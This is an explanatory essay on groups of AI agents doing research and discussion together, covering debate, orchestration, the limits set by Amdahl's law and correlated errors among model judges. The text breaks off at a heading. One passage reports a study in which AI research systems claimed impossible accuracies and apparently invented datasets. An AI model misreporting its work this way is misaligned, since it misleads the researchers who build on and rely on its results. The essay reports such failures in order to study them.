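# Joint research and open-ended discussion between AI systems: what it could produce and how to judge it

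## What counts as AI systems reasoning together

In joint research and open-ended discussion between AI systems, language models read and answer each other's text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which one copy of the company's Claude model directs several others in searching the web. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran a small community of models that published papers for one another, with no human intervention during the run. Whether such systems reason together depends on what they communicate to each other.

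A language model is a program that takes a text and computes which token is likely to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model adds a token, takes the longer text as its new input, and repeats this until the answer is complete. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that don't change while it runs. Everything else it has to work with must be in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text the model can refer to while it writes, including its own response. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, so a fuller window is not always better.

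In an ordinary chat, the model's memory of the conversation is the text itself. At each turn, the software sends the model the whole history again, including its earlier answers. The next message need not come from a person. A program can copy one model's output into another model's input, and the second model continues from it as from any other text. Convention determines how much authority the copied text has. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, a copy of Claude that directs other copies has the role of a user toward them, so its messages count as instructions, while their replies count only as information.

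An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context, and many instances can share the same weights. The philosopher Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that we talk to an entity tied to one conversation's memory, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can search, run code, look at the result and choose the next step. The literature largely agrees on this definition, and the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) gives a similar one. Some researchers call any set of several agents a multi-agent system. The narrower sense, and the useful one for reasoning together, requires that the agents' outputs become inputs to one another.

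### One question in five arrangements

Du and Chung asked their agents about a program that had learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. Does the program still form plans internally, and how do those plans guide its moves? There are at least five ways to put this question to AI systems, which differ in who picks the question, what the systems exchange, what makes them stop and what they produce.

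The simplest method is a majority vote. A person picks the question and must first reduce it to one with answers a program can match and count, such as whether the puzzle-player plans, yes or no. Ten instances of the same model then answer without exchanging anything. Their answers can differ even though their weights are identical, because a model normally chooses its tokens with some randomness. Once all ten have answered, the program returns the most common answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes variants that weight each vote by the confidence the model reports, sometimes after correcting for the general overconfidence of language models. Every variant leaves out the other half of the question, which is how the puzzle-player plans.

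An orchestrator is an agent that can keep track of the whole question while it divides the work among other agents and combines what they return. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and several sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own context window and objective. For the puzzle question, one sub-agent might collect known methods for reading a network's internal states while another, given the right tools, tried them out. The sub-agents report to the lead agent and do not talk to each other, although Anthropic's coding product also offers separate sessions that do exchange messages. The lead agent decides when it has enough findings, and a final agent adds citations to the written report. The results depend heavily on the lead agent's instructions. When an early version asked for research on the semiconductor shortage with little more detail, one sub-agent researched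 the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

In multi-agent debate, the instances read one another's arguments directly. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes one version in which a person poses a question and an odd number of instances answer it separately. If more than half agree, the process ends. Otherwise, each instance receives the question again with the distinct answers and reasoning from the previous round, and either proposes a new answer or sides with an existing one. This repeats until a majority forms or the rounds reach a preset maximum. For example, if five instances split over the puzzle-player, with two for yes, two for no and one undecided, the undecided one reads the other four's arguments before answering again. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), the instances instead speak in a fixed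 order, so later speakers can read what earlier ones wrote in the same round, and a vote after the last round decides the answer. Both versions produce an answer short enough to vote on and a record of the argument.

Du and Chung's own arrangement, Station, is a community of AI agents. The run began with six, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. People supplied the main question and the trained puzzle-player, and the agents chose their own lines of inquiry, though a supervising agent held the others to the directions they had proposed. The agents ran experiments, wrote to each other, published papers in an internal archive and built on what they found there. The run had a limit of 300 steps, after which a separate agent condensed the findings into a report of roughly 8,000 words.

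Communities can follow other rules. In *Symposium* (2026), members publish to a lasting record that need not add up to a common belief, so disagreements can remain unresolved. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) would have agents compete for computing power through calls, review and grants. Agents can also formulate the research question themselves, as in the system Fujimura describes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), though the one or two sentences a person wrote to name the area still seemed to influence the questions it produced.

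In free conversation, the models have no task, so the puzzle-player comes up only if they happen to mention it. Someone writes an opening line, a program passes messages back and forth until a turn limit is reached, and the result is a transcript. One control experiment in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) comes close to this, though the models are given a topic. Two instances, both in the neutral role of discussant, start from a neutral statement on a controversial topic and talk for 20 turns without having to reach a conclusion.

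### Research, discourse and the two senses of "open-ended"

Joint research is work by two or more agents, each drawing on the others' output, towards a usable result such as an answer, a proof, a program or a report. Open-ended discourse is exchange between models with no set result. The two differ in aim, which is hard to judge from the tone of the text. In Ko and Geiping's main experiments, one model supports a policy and the other opposes it. Their exchange may well sound like a research seminar, but the models don't have to reach a verdict. A conversation can also change from one kind to the other, as when two models talking idly come up with a conjecture and start trying to prove it.

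A second distinction is between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks. A task has a checkable answer if a procedure fixed beforehand can determine whether the answer is right, such as running tests on code. An open-ended task has no agreed measure of progress or success. Du and Chung give the example of studying circuits inside a language model. A list of every weight and computation in a circuit would be accurate, but researchers would value it far less than an insightful explanation of how the circuit works. Agents working on an open-ended task can still run experiments that may refute their claims, but they have no agreed way to judge which of the surviving claims are valuable.

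Anthropic calls research open-ended because nobody can predict the steps in advance, but an open-ended research question can still have a definite answer. Anthropic's own example of a research query is to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, and each name can be checked. An open-ended task is also different from open-ended discourse. The puzzle question is an open-ended task, and a group that sets out to answer it is doing joint research, because it has to report to somebody at the end.

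### Hard cases

Ten copies of a model that vote without reading each other's output do not reason together. They could run a week apart and the result would be the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) would still count them as a multi-agent system, because it defines such systems by the number of agents. Its "independent" type does not even vote; an aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them. The paper has a good reason to include this type, since separating the effect of working in parallel from the effect of communicating requires a group that does not communicate. But the definition is too broad to serve as a definition of reasoning together. The same system can also reason together on some questions and not on others. Under the rules in *ARLArena*, a debate ends before any discussion if its members agree at the outset, so the system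 votes on easy questions and debates hard ones.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that some models, working alone and unprompted, write something like a dialogue between imagined experts. The study compared two DeepSeek models on 8,262 problems. R1 was trained to reason at length before it answers, and V3 comes from the same base model without that training. After an adjustment for length, R1's reasoning posed questions and then answered them about 35 percentage points more often than V3's. It also shifted perspective and reconciled opposing views more often. Another language model labeled these behaviors, and its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's.

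Kim, Lai and colleagues argue that this inner argument is part of why such models reason well. Even if they are right, it still takes place in one instance with one context window. Kim, Gu and colleagues rightly do not call self-reflection collaboration, since it all happens within a single sequence of decisions. The finding complicates the case for groups, because if one model can get some of the benefit of an argument by writing both sides, a fair comparison between a group and a single model has to let the single model do so.

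Two instances of one model satisfy the definition because each reads what the other wrote. It is less clear whether having two instances matters, and *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that under some conditions it cannot. Each message is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the model, the role instruction of whoever speaks next and the history so far. Given the same history, a single instance that changes its role instruction at every turn draws from the same distribution. Because this holds at every turn, the two procedures produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The proof assumes that every role sees the same history, that tools return the same result for the same input, that the visible history and the tool results determine who speaks next, and that the model picks its tokens by a fixed rule or with shared random numbers. In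 the paper's tests on seven benchmarks, mostly run with the small model GPT-4o-mini, one instance playing all the roles did about as well as the team.

Agents in real groups tend not to share the same history. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent's having its own local context and only a partial view of the rest as a defining property of a team. Two instances with identical contexts are, for practical purposes, one model taking turns with itself, but instances can inform each other if they have read different papers or if only one of them has run the experiment.

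Two models from different developers are the clearest case of AI systems reasoning together. Their weights differ, changing the role instructions cannot turn one into the other, and the proof does not apply because it assumes a single model throughout. But a mixed pair does not necessarily do better. In a pilot experiment in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, one model matched a mixed team of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku that an automatic search had designed. The experiment covered only one team of two small models, so it is weak evidence either way.

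### Three questions

These cases suggest three separate questions: what groups of AI systems could produce, whether collaboration is the cause when they produce something good, and who can judge the product. Anthropic reported that a team of Claude instances outperformed a single one by 90.2% on its internal research test. This result bears on what a group can produce but leaves the cause open, because Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on a web-browsing test, and its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that a single agent does better on questions that chain several facts together when both sides have the same budget of thinking tokens. Even a well-controlled comparison depends on reliable scoring. Anthropic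 had a model grade the reports for accuracy, completeness and source quality, but it was human testers who noticed that the early agents kept choosing content farms, pages written to rank high in search results, over academic papers.

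## The argument that groups of AI systems could discover more than one alone

The argument for groups predates the language models that now form them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Current systems include companies and scientific communities, so a team of agents that only beat one agent would fall far short of this definition. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives two ways to improve a collective: adding members and organising them better.

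Later authors make a smaller claim. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of autonomous research systems, asserts that collaborating agents can tackle complex scientific problems beyond the reach of any single agent. The argument for this has four premises, and different authors defend different ones:

1. Developers can copy a trained model cheaply and run the copies in parallel.
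2. The copies can share text, code and memory faster than people can.
3. Members of a group can specialise and catch each other's errors.
4. Their results can accumulate, as results do in human science.
5. So a group could reach results that no member would reach alone.

The claim that a group could discover more than any member alone may mean that no member would make the same discoveries in the time available or, more strongly, that none would make them even with as much computation as the whole group used. The ease of copying models and the speed of exchange between them support only the weaker claim, because one copy could do the same work in sequence given enough time. The stronger claim requires specialisation, correction or accumulation to add something that more work by one model would not.

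### Cheap copies

The best-known description of what easily made copies of an AI system could do comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026), citing that essay, reports that he thinks such systems could arrive within one to two years.

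The members of a country of geniuses would be exceptional as well as numerous, and part of Amodei's evidence from biology bears more on ability than on numbers. He observes that a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the major discoveries, and he takes this as a sign of skill rather than random search. If he is right, thousands of copies of a mediocre model might add very little. His example of CRISPR is better evidence for numbers. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More researchers looking for connections might have found this one sooner. Amodei also thinks that many, perhaps most, such discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

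Extra copies help only with work that can be divided among them. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Research projects include both divisible and indivisible work, and a formula from computing shows how much the indivisible part matters.

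### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the time that a job saves when more processors, or more workers, share it. Suppose that one worker needs time T. A fraction p of the work divides perfectly among N workers, and the remaining fraction, 1−p, has to happen in sequence. The sequential part still takes (1−p)T, while the divisible part shrinks to pT/N. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N).

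If a project would take one agent 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be split up but 10 cannot, then p = 0.9. With 10,000 agents, the 90 days shrink to about 13 minutes, but the other 10 days remain, so the speed-up is 9.99.

| Share of work that divides (p) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
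| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |

The limit is 1/(1−p), however many agents there are. When p is 0.9, the first ten agents reach more than half of that limit, and adding another 9,990 does not double what the first ten achieve.

Faster agents can shorten some sequential steps that more agents cannot. Suppose five of the ten sequential days are spent on reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and the other five on waiting for cells to grow. If each of the 10,000 agents also thinks ten times faster, the reasoning takes half a day and the overall speed-up rises to about 18. If they think a hundred times faster, it reaches 19.8. It cannot exceed 20, because the cells still take five days to grow.

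Amodei's reasoning is similar, though he does not use Amdahl's law. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years' worth in that period, but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in one year. Experiments and new hardware take a certain time, and researchers need a certain number of successive rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. Many such sequences could run in parallel, but each would still take a minimum time.

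Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a group can finish a fixed job, not how many jobs it can finish. If 10,000 agents each take on a separate 100-day project, and there are enough laboratories, all 10,000 projects will be finished in 100 days. The law also treats p as a constant, but research can change it. For example, Amodei says new methods might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals. But the formula leaves out the work of coordination, so a real group will do worse than the figures in the table.

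The formula also assumes that the job will succeed, but much of discovery is a search that may fail. If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1−(1−q)^N. With q at one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts succeed about 63% of the time, and 10,000 succeed more than 99.99% of the time. This calculation is more favourable to large groups, but it assumes that the attempts differ from each other and that q is above zero. If every copy overlooks the same possibility, adding more copies won't help find it. A single copy that made all 10,000 attempts in turn would also have the same chance of success, so even here the group's advantage is that it finishes sooner.

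### Faster exchange

Bostrom's chapter lists the ability of at least some kinds of digital minds to share memories as one of their advantages. Language models mostly share information by passing text into one another's context windows, which is more limited but still much faster than scientific publishing. Bolton and Williams (2026), in *AI Scientists Need a Social Network*, argue that the greatest benefit would come from sharing what human scientists leave out of their papers. Journals seldom report failed experiments, so a laboratory can spend a year on an approach that another has already found doesn't work. An AI research system's data, logs and reasoning are digital from the start, and it could post them as it worked. Bolton and Williams compare this to the way bacteria pass genes directly to their neighbours, which lets a useful trait spread without being inherited.

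They sketch two forms such a network might take. One is a forum where laboratories connect their agents to discuss work in progress. The other resembles GitHub, the site where programmers store and combine versions of their code, and would keep a branching record of hypotheses, methods and results. They think agents would also remove an old obstacle to open science, which is that sharing unfinished work takes people time and earns them little credit.

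Coordination becomes harder as a group grows, however, even if its members communicate quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Reading limits the group more than writing does, and faster writing gives each agent more to read. If 1,000 agents each post a 1,000-token report, an agent that reads all million tokens will fill even the largest Claude context window before doing any work of its own.

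In the comments on the reading-group guide, a reader called PhilGoetz argues that human science already suffers from this problem. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blames limited attention. The amount a field can read grows only in proportion to its number of researchers, and most of that reading goes to a few papers, so the number of widely read researchers grows much more slowly than the field.

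PhilGoetz had not published his count, and other readers explained the decline differently, arguing that scientists make the easy discoveries first. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple, while a publishable one a few years later was "insanely hard". PhilGoetz's view seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the same reader doubted. Nobody in the exchange had data that could decide between the explanations. Under either explanation, though, discoveries do not rise in proportion to the number of researchers, and there is no obvious reason why AI agents would be exempt.

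The best reply is that not every agent has to read everything. A lead agent can collect short summaries, or agents can post requests in a shared place and let suitable agents respond. *AutoScientists* (2026), which introduces self-organising teams of agents for long experiments, concludes from earlier work that performance depends on how well the structure fits the task rather than on the number of agents alone. Some groups did worse than their best member. Whether fast exchange helps a group therefore depends on whether it has a good way to decide who reads what.

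### Specialists and critics

*Position: Science is Collaborative* argues that AI for science should imitate research teams instead of pursuing one omniscient model for every problem. According to the paper, literature reviews would be more reliable if agents checked each other's reading, and agents with different perspectives would propose a wider range of hypotheses. During experiments, backup agents could take over when one failed. *Collective Intelligence* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a related survey that has not been peer reviewed, adds a reason to have separate agents propose and review hypotheses. A model that reviews its own hypothesis may carry over the bias that produced it, whereas a separate critic can build its own record of how such hypotheses fail.

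It is less obvious how copies become specialists. People specialise because nobody has time to learn every field, but one language model has already learned from text in most of them. Telling a copy to act as a chemist gives it no new knowledge of chemistry. Copies start to differ when developers train them further on particular fields, or when the copies work from different papers and experiments.

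In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe how an agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different subtask and later recombine the results. A copy that got stuck could start a smaller group, which would dissolve once it had solved the subproblem. They consider conflict between the members useful and want designers to build it in. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect human groups, and Evans and colleagues complain that almost nobody has applied this research to AI reasoning.

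Their main experimental evidence is the study Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote on imagined dialogue inside DeepSeek's R1. That dialogue took place inside one model, so the case for separate agents needs other support.

Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a copy acting as critic may approve a mistake for the same reason that the copy that wrote the work made it. A second model helps less the more often it fails on the same problems as the first. To catch shared mistakes, a group can include models from different developers or use tests that do not depend on any model's opinion, such as running the code.

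Even agents that are real specialists have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents trained on separate fields can come to represent the same concept in incompatible ways, and that a false claim can spread quickly among agents that trust each other. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that designers usually fix the roles in advance for one task, which makes the team hard to adapt to another.

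### Results that accumulate

Evans and colleagues use history to support the claim that knowledge builds up in groups. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not better individual brains. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, so nobody had to work it all out again. Writing and bureaucracy extended this process. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts fitted into the wider economy, but they consider the system he belonged to more intelligent than he was. This history shows that institutions can make groups of people far more capable. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because a language model starts with a large share of that accumulated knowledge in its weights.

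Anything agents add has to be stored outside the model weights, in a record that later agents can read. Agent4Science, a platform from Chenhao Tan's laboratory at the University of Chicago, lets agents with different personalities and expertise share, review and argue about papers. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, the platform is based on the premise that science speeds up when researchers share findings, challenge each other's reasoning and build on each other's work.

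A shared record also preserves mistakes. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a study in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two early AI research systems. One reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where the researchers had added enough noise to the data to make such scores impossible. Both systems seem to have sometimes invented a dataset and claimed to have used the original. A later agent that read only the finished paper would have no reason to doubt it. Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated papers. This would catch some false results before others build on them, but it would add to the work of checking.

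Testing ideas is already slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents make ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing them remains expensive. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they don't make cells grow faster. Mathematics and computing are partial exceptions, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a proof written as code. People still have to understand what the proof means, and Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing agent, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than humans can review them. A group that proposes a thousand times more hypotheses may therefore lengthen the queue without producing more tested results, unless it also gets better at choosing which ones to test.

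Other critics doubt that a community of agents could do what a scientific community does, however quickly it checked its results. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Undark that a predictive model captures only a small part of scientific practice. In his view, that practice depends on researchers' values and on the history of who gets to do science and whose questions go unanswered. Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems at the University of Sydney, objects to comparing agents with scientists at all. He was responding to Agents4Science 2025, a Stanford-organised conference at which AI systems were the primary authors and reviewers. He argues that science consists of interpretation, judgment and critique among people, and that language models only produce plausible sequences of words. The organisers claimed less than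 he feared. They wanted a "relatively safe sandbox" in which to explore whether AI can produce new insights independently, according to Scimex, an Australian science news service.

Evans and colleagues in effect reply that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they expect institutions for agents to work the same way. This is convincing for results that anyone can check, since a proof can be valid even if its author understood nothing. But Leslie's objection still stands, because a group can fill the roles of author and reviewer perfectly and still work on the wrong people's problems.

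### What a group might produce

Groups of AI systems could discover more than a single system in at least five ways: they could produce more of the same kinds of results sooner, produce results that need several specialisms, correct each other's errors, develop new concepts, and make progress on questions that no experiment can settle. Each of these needs different evidence, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

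The least demanding claim is that a group would get the same results sooner, since cheap copies of one agent may be enough for that. Timing the work and counting the distinct results would settle whether it is true. The claim holds if a thousand agents finish in a week what would take one agent a year, but not if the additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or wait for the same laboratory.

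Some results require knowledge from several fields. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* gives the example of Virtual Lab, a team of agents in different scientific roles that worked on the design of nanobodies, small antibody fragments. To find out whether such a team is necessary, researchers would have to give one agent all the specialists' papers and tools, and as much computation as the team used. If the single agent also succeeds, the problem required several kinds of knowledge but not several agents. If it repeatedly fails where the team succeeds, and the team also fails without one of its specialists, that is good evidence that the problem required a team.

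Researchers could test whether AI systems correct each other's mistakes by inserting false steps into proofs or analyses, then comparing a group of critics with one agent that puts the same effort into rereading its own work. If mutual correction helps, the group should find more of the planted errors without rejecting more of the correct steps, since a critic that objected to every step would also find every error. It would count against the group if false claims survived the discussion, or if confident members persuaded a correct member to change its answer.

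New concepts are harder to identify. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas, exploratory creativity searches within an existing way of thinking, and transformational creativity changes the way of thinking. Shahhosseini and colleagues expect debate and specialised roles to encourage the transformational kind, but they present this as a tendency, not a guarantee. Their survey found that the methods of the time mostly achieved only the first two kinds.

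The germ theory of disease, which Amodei lists among biology's conceptual insights, explained particular illnesses and also changed which causes doctors looked for in others. A concept from a group of agents would deserve similar credit if researchers applied it to problems the agents had never considered and reached predictions or proofs they could not easily get otherwise. If researchers could replace the new term with an old one and lose nothing, the agents would only have renamed an existing idea.

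Philosophy proceeds mostly by argument, so agents would not have to wait for laboratory work. In an afternoon, they could go through rounds of objection and reply that might take years in journals. But no measurement will show who was right, and a larger group may not be wiser. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page of organism.earth, Bostrom writes that his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that the more intelligent society is wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right.

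Agreement among the agents is therefore poor evidence of progress. Better evidence would be an objection or distinction that philosophers on opposing sides had missed, that survived their attempts to refute it, and that led some of them to revise their positions. The case for progress would be weaker if the agents' conclusions changed with the order in which they spoke, or if a thousand agents agreed on a view of personal identity that was already the most common in their training text.

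## Why a group needs members who make different mistakes

A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter, but only if the voters tend to make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake gives no information about whether the others are mistaken. Under these conditions, a larger jury (with an odd number of judges, to avoid ties) is more likely to choose the correct answer by majority vote, and a very large one is almost certain to.

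Suppose nine judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(9,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. Adding the chances for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives 25.1% + 25.1% + 16.1% + 6.0% + 1.0%, or about 73%. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure.

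### What shared mistakes cost

Judges who learned from the same books may get the same questions wrong. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The effective number of votes is how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between pairs. The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n−1)ρ, because each vote varies together with the n−1 others. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much. However large the panel, the result stays below 1/ρ.

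Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among the 100 people who had labeled each pair counted as correct. For every two models, Kohli calculated the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to lists of right and wrong answers. The average was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. In a second test, where the models chose the better of two responses to a prompt, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine models were worth 1.99 votes.

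All nine models were wrong at the same time on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the models all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 94% when Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual strengths.

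The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But you need the correct answers to know which model is best. Without them, a vote was still better than picking a model at random, since the average panel member scored only about 67.5% on the main test.

Models might also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. This explained 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, or 13.5% with finer groups. People share mistakes too. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, since people's answers also defined what was correct.

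A panel with two effective votes can be more accurate than two judges. Suppose the nine judges from the first example all copy one judge on a random 44% of questions and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.44, as in Kohli's second test, and the majority is right on 0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 73.3%, or about 67% of questions. That is below the 73% for nine independent judges but above the 60% for a single judge. Adding more judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above about 82%, because it would still be right on only 60% of the copied questions.

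Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges with publicly available weights are worth 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations and found they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. A panel with heavily overlapping errors can therefore be useful, but its unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

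### Models from different developers

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

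When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

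Random guessing is a low standard, however. Test authors write some wrong answers to be tempting, and models that reason differently might still choose them. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the count of shared errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error, and this affects the best models most because they make the fewest real errors. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern without a multiple-choice key, when they compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings.

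Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that adjusts for accuracy more directly. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that barely prefer different answers count as similar.

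By this measure, leading models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger one gained more on tasks where the two differed more. Evidently, a weaker model's labels can improve a stronger model if the weaker one has learned different things, and this benefit is smaller when the two are alike.

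### Diverse searchers and copies of the best

The members of a group can also take turns improving a solution, and here too differences can matter more than individual ability. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page proved a theorem to this effect in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver starts from some solution and looks for a better one, never accepting a worse one. No solver reaches the single best solution from every starting point, but wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver in the population can improve the solution. One solver also does better on average than any other. Under these conditions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a sufficiently large team chosen from it at random will beat an equally large team of its best performers.

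For example, suppose a problem has four solutions worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Solver X can get from 1 or 3 to 4, but cannot improve on 2. Solver Y can only get from 2 to 3. Averaged over the four starting solutions, X ends with 3.5 points and Y with 2.75. Ten copies of X still average 3.5, because they all get stuck when they start at 2. X and Y together always reach 4, because Y can move the group from 2 to 3 and X can then move it from 3 to 4.

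The proof relies on the same effect. A large enough pool contains many copies of the best solver, so the team of top performers consists entirely of copies, which all get stuck in the same places. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion, because it compares a varied team with a team of clones and assumes that somebody can always help. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on whether a university or a company should hire for diversity instead of ability.

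Thompson's objection is convincing for human teams, since no employer can hire ten copies of its best engineer. It is weaker for AI, where running ten copies of the best model is common and cheap. The copies share the same weights, though their answers can vary. The assumption that somebody can always help is more doubtful. If every available model has the same blind spot, mixing models will not overcome it.

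The theorem also assumes that the solvers can tell which of two solutions is better. Running the code may settle this for a program, but a panel of models answering legal questions has no such test, so a right answer from one model helps only if the group can recognize it some other way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group as a whole knows the answers.

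### The same ideas from different models

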